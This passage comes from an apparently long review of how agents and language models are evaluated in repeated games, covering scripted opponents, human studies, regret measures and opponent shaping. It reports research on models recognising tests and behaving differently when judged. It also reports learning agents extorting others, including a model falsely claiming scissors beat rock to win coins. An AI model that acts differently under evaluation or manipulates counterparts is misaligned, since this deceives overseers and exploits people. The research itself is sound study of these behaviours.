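| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 | Worse than chance |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 | At chance |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 | Better than chance |

All three models earned much more when prompted to predict their opponent's move before choosing their own, although only GPT-4.1 predicted well. Gemini's predictions were less accurate than coin flips, yet its payoff rose by more than half. Groups that changed their choice more often tended to earn more, so the prompt may have helped partly by disrupting patterns in the models' choices. An agent facing an opponent that learns can gain as much from being hard to predict as from predicting well.

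*Beyond Successful Play* (2026) provides a clearer case of skill that didn't carry over. It tested language models in a game between a hider and a seeker. One model, trained by reinforcement learning, earned 38.3 as seeker and 33.4 as hider against a script that played Win-Stay Lose-Shift. It earned 1.0 and 0.5 against an opponent that modelled how its counterpart learns, and lost 8.6 and 17.5 against GPT-5.4. Each figure comes from only 20 matches, but the differences are large. Judged only by its games against the script, the model would have seemed an excellent player.

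### People who hardly changed their play

An older experiment suggests that the kind of opponent may matter less. In Shachat and Swarthout (2002), *Learning about Learning in Games through Experimental Control of Strategic Interdependence*, pairs of people played games with two choices, Left and Right. After 23 rounds, the experimenters secretly replaced each person's partner with a learning algorithm set up to resemble human play. The algorithms gradually gave more weight to choices that had paid well.

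In three of the four roles that people played, how often they chose Left did not differ significantly from games between people, though in one of the three the difference was close to significant. The fourth role, in a game of pursuit and evasion, did show a significant difference. If people play much the same way against everyone, a test against one kind of opponent should predict their play against others.

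However, an average such as the share of Left choices can hide differences in how people respond to their opponents. The algorithms also gave people little reason to change how they played. They moved towards the best reply to whatever the person was doing, but so cautiously that they earned no more than a human player would have.

Earlier experiments that Shachat and Swarthout review show that people respond when there is more to gain. In a 1972 study, a computer chose between two moves with fixed odds of 60 to 40. People slowly learned to exploit it, and by the later rounds they chose the best reply about 75% of the time. In a 1967 study, the computer learned, in a sense, by always choosing the best reply to the person's past choices. People still earned substantially more against it than safe play would have guaranteed, and even more when it used only the last five rounds.

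A learning opponent isn't necessarily harder to beat than a fixed one. A program that always plays the best reply to past choices tends to repeat itself for long stretches, and people can exploit that. An algorithm that slightly adjusts the probabilities of its moves after each round is much harder to exploit. This fits the results for rock-paper-scissors, where students beat the simplest adaptive bots but couldn't beat a fixed bot with a complicated rule.

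### Seeing a pattern and failing to use it

A poor score against a stable bot can have several causes, which don't all predict the same result against an adaptive bot. Cross, Brockbank and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition*, tried to separate these causes using an agent built on GPT-4o, a much older model. The agent wrote down guesses about its opponent's strategy, checked them against later moves, and acted on the best one. Against the seven stable bots, it mostly succeeded and failed where people did. When given a description of the bot's strategy, it won more than 80% of rounds against six of the seven, so its main difficulty was thinking of the right pattern.

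*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) found a different bottleneck in three open language models: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. The models played repeated games with two actions, A and B, against opponents that chose with fixed odds. The researchers trained simple statistical models to estimate those odds from the language model's internal activity just before it chose, and they call this estimate an internal belief. These estimates were more accurate than the answers the language models gave when asked directly.

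The models made poor use of this information. In about 95% of games, the best reply to the internal belief would have earned more than the model's own play. Llama's play covered only 34.4% of the distance between choosing at random and playing perfectly. If it had acted on its internal belief, it would have gained 96.2% of what it was missing. (In these games the belief may be little more than a count of the opponent's past moves, since the researchers could estimate the odds almost as well from the bare record.)

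Some of this apparent waste could be caution. The prompt included a warning that players "may adapt their strategies", although these opponents never did, and a player who expects an opponent to adapt has reason to avoid being predictable. But caution doesn't explain why the models favoured the letter A. They often chose A with a probability above 90% when it was the better action, but were much less likely to choose B when B was better. This habit does no harm against a fixed opponent in games where A is the best reply, but a learning opponent could detect and exploit it.

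The gap between belief and action is smaller in newer models. For GPT-5.4 mini, it mostly disappeared in games with two actions but returned in games with three, the number in rock-paper-scissors.

Sobotka and colleagues also tested how well models revise their beliefs when the opponent is one of two possible types. As a game went on, the revisions became too small, and by round 10 their correlation with the correct revisions had fallen to less than half its initial value. This does limited harm against an opponent whose odds never change, because a good early estimate remains good. But if an opponent changed how it played in round 10, the model would keep responding to the opponent's earlier play.

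## How much depends on what the player believes about its counterpart?

A player may treat the same opponent differently depending on what it believes that opponent is. In two experiments, people played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against the same computer program, which used a zero-determinant strategy, a kind that controls how the two players' scores relate. People cooperated far more if they knew their opponent was a program and had 500 rounds to learn how it played.

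### Zero-determinant strategies

A *zero-determinant strategy* is a reactive script that forces a fixed linear relation between the two players' average payoffs, whatever the other player does. William Press and Freeman Dyson described these strategies in 2012. Each one specifies a first move and a probability of cooperating after each possible outcome of the previous round (CC, CD, DC or DD, with the script's own move listed first).

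Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, tested four of these scripts on people. The strongly extortionate one opened with defection and then cooperated with probabilities of 9/13, 0, 7/13 and 0. With Axelrod's scores, mutual defection earns each player 1 point a round, and over a long game this script forces the relation

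player's average − 1 = ⅓ × (script's average − 1).

Whatever the player gains over mutual defection, the script gains three times as much. The last column of the table shows why, by comparing the script's chance of cooperating in the next round with the move it has just made (1 for cooperation, 0 for defection).

| Outcome | Script's gain over 1 point | Player's gain over 1 point | Script's gain minus three times the player's | Change in the script's cooperation |
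|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 2 | 2 | −4 | −4/13 |
| CD | −1 | 4 | −13 | −1 |
| DC | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/13 |
| DD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every row, the last number is 1/13 of the one before it. However the player behaves, the changes in the last column must average zero over a long game, because a chance of cooperating can't rise above 1 or fall below 0. The column before it must then average zero too, which is the relation above.

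The player's best reply is to cooperate in every round. The script then defects in 36% of rounds and earns 3.73 points a round, while the player earns 1.91. If the player always defects, both sides earn 1 point a round.

A *generous* zero-determinant strategy uses the 3 points of mutual cooperation as its baseline. With the strongly generous script, the player falls short of 3 points by a third as much as the script does. Constant cooperation earns both sides 3 points, while constant defection earns the player 2.23 and the script 0.69. Switching from constant defection to constant cooperation therefore gains the player 0.77 points a round with this script and 0.91 with the extortionate one. Someone who cared only about points would cooperate fully with both. (The two mild scripts work the same way, with a fraction of two thirds instead of one third.)

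### Sixty people who did not know what they faced

Hilbe and colleagues had 60 biology students each play 60 rounds against one of the four scripts. The instructions did not mention whether the opponent was a person or a computer. Six students took part at a time, so many of them presumably thought they were playing each other.

| | With extortionate scripts | With generous scripts |
|---|---|---|
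| Cooperation, all 60 rounds | 34.2% | 67.7% |
| Cooperation, first ten rounds | 30.3% | 53.0% |
| Cooperation, last ten rounds | 39.7% | 76.0% |
| People who always cooperated in the last ten rounds | under 14% | over 63% |
| People who never cooperated in the last ten rounds | a third | 1 of 30 |

The extortionate scripts outscored the people they played but earned less than the generous scripts (about 20 euro cents a round compared with nearly 24).

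Against the strong extortioner, each drop of ten percentage points in a person's cooperation rate cost the script 2.9 cents a round and the person 1.1 cents. Hilbe and colleagues interpret this as costly punishment, in which people give up money so that an unfair partner loses more. An experiment with two human players could hardly have shown this, because refusing to cooperate is costly only if the other player would have rewarded cooperation. The experimenters could calculate the cost of refusing only because they knew the script's four probabilities.

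But the players didn't know those probabilities. Some may have taken the script for a stubborn defector and refused in order to protect themselves. Others may have believed they were playing a person and hoped to teach that person to share.

Ordinary reciprocity could also explain most of the gap. Across all four scripts, people cooperated 81.1% of the time after the script had cooperated and 22.0% after it had defected. A player who always cooperated at those rates would cooperate in about 37% of rounds with the extortionate scripts and 63% with the generous ones, close to the observed 34% and 68%. The rates come from the same games, so this isn't independent evidence, but it suggests that people could have resisted extortion without noticing it, just by returning defection for defection. Hilbe and colleagues also point to reciprocity, and suggest that a wish for fair outcomes may motivate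 it. More than half the participants reported that equality had influenced their decisions.

### Told or not told, 60 rounds or 500

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, asked whether people had cooperated so little because they didn't know what they were facing or because they had too little time to learn. They divided 256 students into eight groups of 32, and each group played against either the strongly extortionate or the strongly generous script. Half of the groups were told that their opponent was a fixed computer program, and the others only that it was "a fixed opponent". Some groups played about 60 rounds and others about 500.

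In three of the four conditions, people cooperated clearly less with the extortioner than with the generous script. The exception was people who knew they were playing a computer and played 500 rounds. They cooperated in 68.4% of rounds with the extortioner and 64.5% with the generous script, a difference that could easily be chance. Their cooperation with the extortioner rose from 56.3% in the first 100 rounds to 75.7% in the last 100, while it declined over the 500 rounds among people who didn't know they were playing a computer.

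Against these informed and experienced players, the extortionate script earned 2.94 points a round and the generous one 2.26, the reverse of what Hilbe and colleagues had found. The linear relation implies that people earned about 1.65 points a round against the extortionate script and 2.75 against the generous one, although they cooperated about equally with both.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues found that people who had been told their opponent was a program were more willing to cooperate after it defected, so the information changed how they responded to defection and not just how often they cooperated on average. They suggest that people demand less fairness from a machine than from a person. But the information may also persuade people that the opponent can't learn, in which case they have no reason to withhold cooperation to teach it to cooperate. Calling the opponent "fixed" may not have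 made this clear to everyone, because "a fixed opponent" can also mean the same opponent throughout. The researchers leave open whether people would treat a person with a fixed strategy as they treat a computer. An experimenter could test this by having a person follow the script's rule and telling the players so.

### People who know they face a machine

*The Behavioral Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (March, 2019) reviews 90 economic experiments with computer players, excluding those that hid the use of computers from participants. March concludes that people generally act more selfishly and more rationally with computers than with other people, and that they often learn to exploit computers, including ones that respond to their choices.

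The change towards rational play need not come from selfishness, because a computer with a known strategy is also easier to predict than a person. Akiyama and colleagues studied markets in which people trade an asset whose true value they can work out. Prices strayed only half as far from that value when a single person traded with computers and knew they followed the theoretically correct strategy. A person in such a market doesn't have to guess whether other traders will make mistakes.

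Believing that a computer might take part can change people's behavior even when none does. Farjam and Kirchkamp ran asset markets with only human traders, and price bubbles were smaller when the traders thought that computers might be present. But in several auction experiments, people bid much the same against computers as against people. March also notes that few of the 90 experiments set out to compare the two kinds of opponent. In two of his categories, 33 of 53 experiments did not compare them.

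When a study compares human and computer opponents, both the player's belief about the opponent and the opponent's moves usually change. *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) separated the two. In the study, 698 people played at least 50 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with either a person or a bot. About half received correct information about their partner, and the rest received false information.

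What people believed about their partner made no significant difference in the first round. In rounds 2 and 3, people who thought their partner was a bot cooperated less than people who thought it was human, even when the partners had made the same moves. Over the whole game, people cooperated more with a bot they took for a human than with an actual person, but cooperation was about ten percentage points lower when they were told it was a bot, which removed this advantage. Another 190 people read a message advising them to treat the bot as if it were human, and they behaved much like those who had not read it.

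The bot adapted to people's moves, so this loss may reflect both what they believed about the bot and how the bot responded to their play. The bot's expected payoff started at the level of mutual cooperation and fell as people defected, after which the bot became less likely to try for cooperation. People's distrust could therefore have made the bot a worse partner, which would have given them further reason to defect. A script that ignored the players' moves would have isolated the effect of the belief.

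### People playing language models

*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) reports that Dvorak and colleagues found less trust, fairness and cooperation when people knew that the other player was GPT. *Playing Against the Machine*, the study of people playing repeated games with GPT-5.2, found more cooperation with the model. Among participants who could chat before every round, those playing GPT-5.2 cooperated about 8 percentage points more than those playing other people. The gap was there from the first round, but it was only borderline significant overall, and in the last three games it was too small to distinguish from zero.

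Chat may have overcome a bias against machines, but the experiment can't show this, because no group played other people without chat. GPT-5.2 also behaved differently from the human partners. It wrote longer messages, opened with cooperation in at least nine games out of ten and rarely defected first. Tit-for-Tat was the most common estimated strategy with human partners, at 40%, and absent with GPT-5.2. But when people chatted with GPT-5.2 before every round, only 16% of rounds followed a defection, so *Playing Against the Machine* treats these estimates with caution.

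Players can also hold wrong beliefs about language models without doing worse as a result. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), 72 students played a guessing game in groups of three. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to two thirds of the average wins. If all the players expect each other to reason perfectly, they all choose 0. The students guessed 29 on average against other students and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude. Those who chose 0 against the models often said they expected the models to reason well.

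In fact, both models, which are now old versions, guessed 50. Any guess below 50 wins against two guesses of 50, so a student who chose 0 was as sure to win as one who had predicted the models perfectly, and no one could detect the mistake from the prize money. Some of the drop from 29 to 23 may also have come from practice, since the students always faced the models after several rounds against people.

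### What language models do when told whom they face

Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, gave 28 language models the same guessing game and described the other players as humans, other AI models, or "AI models like you", with 50 trials for each description. The description clearly affected the guesses of 21 models. Their typical median guess was 20 against humans and 0 against either kind of AI. Guessing 20 against humans was sensible, because the students in Barak and Costa-Gomes's experiment averaged 29 against each other, and two thirds of 29 is about 19.

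The other seven models either showed no clear difference or showed an odd pattern. GPT-3.5 Turbo's median was 50 against every counterpart, Claude 3.5 Haiku's was 22 and GPT-4.1 nano's was 0.

Kim describes the 21 models as self-aware, but a model could produce the main result just by expecting AI players to reason further than people do. Adding the words "like you" lowered the models' medians by only about one point on average, and 13 of the 21 medians did not change (12 of these were already at 0).

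A one-round game shows how a belief affects a first move, but not how it affects responses to the counterpart's moves. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had pairs of models play a 20-round public goods game in which each could contribute up to 10 points a round. They told each model either that its partner was "another AI agent" or that it was playing itself, though its real partner was a different model. They also told each model to favour the common good or its own payoff, or gave it neither instruction.

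In the first version of the experiment, a model's average contribution changed by up to 4.2 points when it believed it was playing itself, and the direction depended on the instructions. When both models had neutral instructions, the change was at most about half a point. The researchers then reworded the prompt, stopped reminding the models who their partner was, and no longer asked for their reasoning. The largest change fell to 1.3 points, and the effect reversed direction in 14 of the 36 comparisons. These figures suggest that much of the effect depended on the wording, though Long and Teplica describe it as slightly less pronounced in the second version. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes commented on the reminders, once noting "the SEVENTH reminder", so the reminders may also have mattered.

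A description can also have a very large effect. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, had nine models play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma and gave each model a score for how similar the other player was to it. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. The table shows how the models played as the score rose from 0% to 100%, with ten trials at each level.

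| Model | Cooperation as the similarity score rises |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | From never to always, becoming complete at a score between 60% and 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Up to 70% at a score of 80%, then back to zero |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Never |
| GPT-4o | Mixed at every score, rising slowly |

The models mostly wrote that cooperating was best for themselves, because a similar player would probably make the same choice. They seldom appealed to the common good. Suppose the other player matches the model's choice with probability *q* and otherwise does the opposite. With Axelrod's scores, cooperating then earns 3*q* points on average and defecting earns *q* + 5(1 − *q*), so cooperation looks better when *q* is above 5/7, or about 71%. More often, the models assumed that a player who did not match them would defect, which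 lowers the threshold to 1/3. Decision theorists disagree about whether such reasoning is sound, because the model's choice does not cause the other player's.

This reasoning gives a model no reason to cooperate with an ordinary script, because the script's moves are unrelated to how the model thinks. A model that always defects against scripts might therefore still cooperate with a copy of itself, even in a single round. It might also cooperate by mistake. Kundu and colleagues found that Gemini and Claude responded even to similarity scores that were random noise, and that three models sometimes cooperated after learning only that a score existed but was unavailable.

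Some facts about a counterpart that strongly affect people's choices seem to have little effect on some models. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated in 56.1% of decisions when they kept the same partner and 28.5% when partners changed. This makes sense, because a new partner can't repay earlier cooperation or punish an earlier defection. But when partners changed, Gemma's cooperation fell only from 93% to 88%, and Phi's rose from 28% to 50%. Qwen cooperated every time in both conditions.

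Neither Kim nor Long and Teplica told models that they were playing a fixed program, the description that matters most for interpreting scripted tests. Das and Dube mentioned a "fixed opponent" in their prompts, while Sobotka and colleagues warned that players might adapt, although both studies used opponents whose rules never changed. Differences between such studies may therefore come partly from what the models believed about their opponents. A tester could measure this by running the same script with different descriptions of the opponent, such as a fixed program, a learning program, a person and a copy of the model. If the model responds differently to the same recent history, the description has changed its behavior.

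### When the model recognizes a test

A model may also suspect that there is no real counterpart. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. The models judged 746 records of chats and longer tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. A model's score is roughly the chance that it rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each of the three companies' model families, the newest model scored highest.

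The models may have judged partly by style. All of them tended to rate conversations written by Claude models as more like real use, and among real conversations, differences between the models that wrote them explained 11% of the variation in how test-like they seemed. Models may also notice more when asked directly than they would unprompted, so Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper bound.

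The difference also appears in models' internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) studied six language models and reports that a simple statistical model could separate test prompts from real ones using the internal activity of any of the six, with scores above 0.7 on the same scale. According to *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025), larger models are better at detecting tests.

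Recognizing a test may change what a model does, but it doesn't have to. Li and colleagues cite experiments, including one by Abdelnabi and Salem and another by Hua and colleagues, in which altering the internal activity linked to test awareness changed models' safety-related behavior. A prompt that lists the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma and reports points after each round is probably easier to recognize as a test than most records in *EvalDetectBench*, since few real users would write such a prompt.

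Recognizing a test can make a model look better or worse than it is. Li and colleagues note that a model may behave well because it expects to be judged, or badly because it sees that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. A model that defects against a script because the points are imaginary might cooperate with a real customer, and one that cooperates because it expects to be graded might not.

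## What appears only when the counterpart's later moves depend on the agent's?

A tester can misjudge an agent even if it doesn't recognize the test and treats a script exactly as it would treat anyone else. This can happen when some of the counterpart's moves were replies to the agent, but the tester considers only how well the agent responded to the counterpart.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) defined this mistake formally in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*. In online learning, an *oblivious* adversary fixes its moves in advance, so the agent's reward in a round depends only on the agent's move in that round. An *adaptive* adversary can base its moves on everything the agent has done so far. Always Defect is oblivious, and Tit-for-Tat is adaptive in this sense.

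### Two kinds of regret

*Regret* is the number of points an agent lost by not making the same move, *y*, in every round. There are two ways to calculate it. If *u*ₜ stands for the points in round *t* and *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on for the agent's actual moves, then for the best choice of *y*:

ordinary regret = sum over all rounds of *u*ₜ(*a*₁, …, *a*ₜ₋₁, *y*) − *u*ₜ(*a*₁, …, *a*ₜ)

policy regret = sum over all rounds of *u*ₜ(*y*, …, *y*) − *u*ₜ(*a*₁, …, *a*ₜ)

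Ordinary regret measures how much better the agent would have done with a different current move, given the same history and the same moves by the counterpart. Policy regret measures how much better the agent would have done with a different history of moves, including how the counterpart would have reacted to them. The two are equal against an oblivious adversary, whose moves don't depend on the agent's.

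They differ completely for an agent that plays 100 rounds against Tit-for-Tat.

| Agent | Points earned | Best steady course against a replay of Tit-for-Tat's moves | Ordinary regret | Best steady course against Tit-for-Tat itself | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 104 | 104, by defecting | 0 | 300, by cooperating | 196 |
| Always cooperates | 300 | 500, by defecting | 200 | 300, by cooperating | 0 |

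The constant defector faced one cooperative move and 99 defections, and defecting was the best answer to every one of them. By ordinary regret it played perfectly, while the cooperator, with almost three times as many points, wasted 200. Any replay of a Prisoner's Dilemma gives this verdict, because defecting always earns more within a single round. (Zero policy regret doesn't mean perfect play either. An agent that cooperates for 99 rounds and defects in the last earns 302, but that isn't a steady course.)

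Arora, Dekel and Tewari point out that ordinary regret compares the agent's payoff with what other moves would have earned if the counterpart had still responded to the agent's actual moves. An agent can therefore keep its regret low by provoking the counterpart until no alternative looks better. Defecting against Grim Trigger does this, because Grim Trigger then defects in every later round and cooperating no longer helps the agent.

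### Replayed transcripts

The same problem affects tests that replay a transcript. Suppose a tester takes a customer's messages from a haggling session with one model and sends them to another. If the new model opens with a generous offer, the recorded customer will still complain about the old model's stingy one. The test measures how the model treats someone who ignores what it says, which may have little to do with how it would treat the customer. The "yoked" players in Downing and Ritter's experiment, whose cooperation fell over time, were in the same position as the new model.

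A replay can still measure an agent's single response to a given history. The tester shows the agent the record up to some point, including the earlier agent's moves, and asks only for the next move, so the counterpart doesn't need to reply. However, the new agent's own moves might never have led to that history.

If the counterpart is a reactive script rather than a human customer, the tester can run it again while the agent, or a stand-in for it, follows another course. By comparing the runs, the tester can tell that the constant defector lost 196 points.

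### Opponents that never forgive

Regret is sublinear if it grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Arora, Dekel and Tewari proved that no agent can guarantee sublinear policy regret against every adaptive adversary.

The proof uses an opponent that responds to the agent's first move for the rest of the game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it could defect forever if the agent opens with one particular move and cooperate forever otherwise. If cooperation is the move it punishes, an agent that opens with cooperation can earn at most 1 point a round from then on, while constant defection would have earned 5. If it punishes defection, an agent that opens with defection is also limited to 1 point, while constant cooperation would have earned 3. The agent learns which opponent it faces only when it is too late to avoid the punishment.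 Randomizing the opening doesn't solve the problem, because the opponent can punish whichever opening is more likely. Yet the agent's ordinary regret will be close to zero if it defects from then on.

A tester is better placed than the agent here, because the tester can restart the game and try both openings.

Policy regret is easier to keep low if the adversary's memory is bounded, meaning that its behavior depends only on the agent's last *m* moves. Arora, Dekel and Tewari showed how to adapt an ordinary learning algorithm so that its policy regret is sublinear against any such adversary. The agent repeats the same move for a whole block of rounds, and the algorithm treats the average result as a single round's result. If the blocks are much longer than *m*, the adversary is responding only to the current move for most of each block.

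Against Tit-for-Tat, which repeats the agent's previous move, an agent that compares single rounds finds that defecting always earns 1 or 2 points more than cooperating. If it compares blocks of ten rounds instead, its own results favor cooperation. A block of cooperation averages 3 points a round after another block of cooperation and 2.7 after a block of defection. A block of defection averages 1.4 and 1 in the same two cases.

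Agents learn more slowly when the goal is low policy regret rather than low ordinary regret. For a choice among a fixed set of moves, the guaranteed limit on policy regret grows with the number of rounds to the power 2/3, while the limit on ordinary regret grows with the square root. Halving the guaranteed limit on average regret per round therefore takes about eight times as many rounds for policy regret, compared with four times as many for ordinary regret.

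"Memory" here refers only to the agent's moves, so some very simple scripts have unlimited memory. Win-Stay Lose-Shift uses only the last outcome, but that outcome includes its own last move, which depended on the outcome before. It therefore cooperates whenever the agent has defected an even number of times since the game began. Grim Trigger's memory is also unlimited, and a single exploratory defection makes it defect for the rest of the game.

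### When the two kinds of regret conflict

Low policy regret doesn't guarantee low ordinary regret. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) constructs a game in which an agent can't achieve both. In a simple version, after two A's in a row, another A earns half a point and B earns a full point. After anything else, both moves earn nothing. Always playing A earns half a point a round, the highest average possible in the long run. But in a replay with the counterpart's moves held fixed, B would have earned twice as much in nearly every round, so the agent has high ordinary regret. An agent that repeats A, A, B has no ordinary regret but earns only a third of a point a round.

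The conflict disappears if both players use low-regret learning algorithms that are stable, meaning that changing the other side's last few moves would barely change what the algorithm does next. A replay is then a reasonable stand-in for the real counterpart. Tit-for-Tat is not at all stable, since changing one move reverses its reply. Low regret also doesn't guarantee a good outcome, because two stable algorithms that learn from single-round payoffs will both learn to defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma and have no regret of either kind.

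### The same average, opposite effects on a learner

A fixed rule can also determine what a learning counterpart ends up doing. For example, the agent under test could be the strongly extortionate script that Hilbe and colleagues tested on people, which gains three times as much over mutual defection as the other player does. Against a program that flips a coin, this agent cooperates in about 29% of rounds and looks merely grudging. The table uses Axelrod's scores to compare it with a program that cooperates at random in 29% of rounds.

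| | Random 29% program | Extortionate rule |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation against a coin flip | 29% | 29% |
| Points a round against a coin flip: agent, coin | 2.56, 1.52 | 2.56, 1.52 |
| Best reply for a counterpart that learns | Always defect | Always cooperate |
| Points a round once it has settled on this: agent, counterpart | 0.71, 2.17 | 3.73, 1.91 |

Neither the cooperation rates nor the scores against the coin distinguish the two agents. The four conditional responses would, and a tester who recorded them could work out the last two rows. But the last row also holds only if the counterpart learns well enough to find its best reply and cares only about points. Most people who faced this script did not settle on full cooperation. To predict how an agent and a learner will interact, a tester has to know how the learner learns as well as how the agent responds.

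### Opponent shaping

An agent can also be trained to influence a counterpart that learns. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) calls this *opponent shaping* and defines it as acting to manipulate the other player's learning and resulting behavior.

When two programs use reinforcement learning to play the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, each treating the other as a fixed part of its surroundings, they usually end up defecting. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) addressed this by changing what such a program tries to improve. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the settings that determine the two players' rules, and *V*₁ the first player's expected total points. An ordinary learner adjusts θ₁ to increase *V*₁(θ₁, θ₂). The paper's method, LOLA, adjusts θ₁ to increase *V*₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ is the change the other player is about to make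 to its own rule. That change depends partly on θ₁. If the first player's rule rewards cooperation, the other player will next adjust its own towards cooperation, and LOLA takes this benefit into account.

According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), two LOLA programs surprised the researchers by learning to cooperate through something close to Tit-for-Tat. But LOLA looks only one adjustment ahead and assumes the other player is an ordinary learner. *COLA* (2022) calls this "arrogant" because each LOLA program accounts for its influence on the other's learning but not for the other's influence on its own.

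Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) removed both limits in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*. Their program, M-FOS, treats a series of games as one long game in which each step is a complete game and the other player learns between steps. M-FOS chooses a new rule for each game and tries to maximize its total score over the series. It doesn't need to know how the other player learns, which is one reason *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) uses it as a case study.

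In these games, mutual cooperation was worth −1 point a round and mutual defection −2. Against an ordinary learner, M-FOS averaged −0.51 and the learner −2.14. The learner would have scored higher by always defecting, which guarantees an average of at least −2. M-FOS played Tit-for-Tat until the learner was cooperating, then switched back and forth between an extortionate rule and plain defection. The learner changed its rule too slowly to keep up. When M-FOS faced a player that could see its next rule and find the best reply, it settled on something close to a zero-determinant extortion strategy and averaged −0.71. When trained with copies of itself, it mostly arrived at Tit-for-Tat.

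The paper also describes M-FOS as the first learning algorithm to exploit LOLA, scoring −0.73 to LOLA's −2.09. The researchers trained M-FOS with two methods and reported the better one for each pairing. With the other method, M-FOS and LOLA both averaged about −1, the score for mutual cooperation.

A test against scripts can't reveal whether an agent can influence how its counterpart learns, because a script doesn't learn. It also can't reveal how easily a counterpart could manipulate the agent's own learning.

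### Language models that learn from each other

In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained two copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. One, an ordinary learner, saw only the last round's moves and was updated after every 20-round game. The other, the shaper, also saw a running count of past outcomes and was updated only after every five games, so its training rewarded moves that benefited it after the learner had changed.

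Two ordinary learners ended in mutual defection, each scoring 1 point a round. When a learner played a shaper instead, the learner scored 0.10 and the shaper 3.96. The shaper first reduced its cooperation, then held it steady for a while so that the learner would keep cooperating, then slowly withdrew the rest. When a learner started out less cooperative, the shaper had to encourage it for longer before exploiting it.

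The learner could have earned at least 1 point a round by defecting. Perhaps by then it defected so rarely that training had no chance to reinforce defection. A test after training would have shown a model that keeps cooperating with a partner who almost always defects, a disposition that a test before training would not have shown.

Shaping can also help both sides. In the Stag Hunt, a game in which both players must take the same risk to get the best result, two ordinary learners averaged 1.30 points when they played each other. When a shaper played a learner, they averaged 3.96 each.

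A model that is learning can also exploit one that isn't. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 7B to earn as much as possible against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model that was kept fixed at low reasoning effort. In each round, the players privately received a hand of rock, paper or scissors, exchanged messages, and proposed how to divide some coins. The coins were worth ten times as much to the player with the winning hand. After about 50 training steps, the smaller model began to exploit the larger one. It sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get more coins, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this.

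The researchers repeated the training against a model trained with Advantage Alignment, a shaping method. It encourages moves that help the other player when the model's own recent results have been good, and moves that hurt the other player when they have been bad. The new learner failed to exploit this model and learned to cooperate with it. The model was no longer learning, so its rule alone made cooperation the best reply, as Tit-for-Tat's does. The method is not fully reliable, since two of eight training runs produced greedy models, and the researchers can't rule out that some learner would find a weakness.

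### Perfect against scripts, open to extortion

An agent that quickly works out which script it faces and finds the best reply would score very highly in most scripted tests. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* presents fast adaptation to a changed opponent as a strength. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) found that fast adaptation can also be a weakness.

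The researchers trained small neural networks, much simpler than language models, in 100-round games. One network played only against scripts with a one-round memory and randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating. It learned to identify the script and switch to the best reply within a single game. The researchers then froze this network and trained a new one against it. The new network learned to extort the frozen one by making cooperation its better option while keeping most of the benefit for itself. When two such extortioners trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation, and they ended up cooperating.

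Networks also learned to cooperate without separate stages when they played half their games against random scripts and half against each other, and weren't told which was which. Networks that knew whom they were facing ended up defecting, as did networks that never met scripts. The networks that never met scripts also missed some early training on scripted games, so their opponents may not fully explain the difference. Scripts were therefore useful training partners, although success against them alone had left the first network open to extortion.

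### What learners do off the usual path

When two players follow their rules, only some outcomes occur, and game theorists call these the path of play. *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compares people and learning algorithms on and off this path. The algorithms used Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated value of each move after each outcome and updates it from experience. Pairs of algorithms trained together until their rules stopped changing, then played another 1,000 rounds.

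The study compared people with algorithms in twelve versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, which had different rewards for mutual cooperation and different chances of another round. People cooperated more than algorithms trained with the standard settings in all twelve versions, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. In one version, people cooperated in 60% of rounds and these algorithms in fewer than 1%. Algorithms that explored much more during training cooperated slightly more than people in the two versions most favorable to cooperation.

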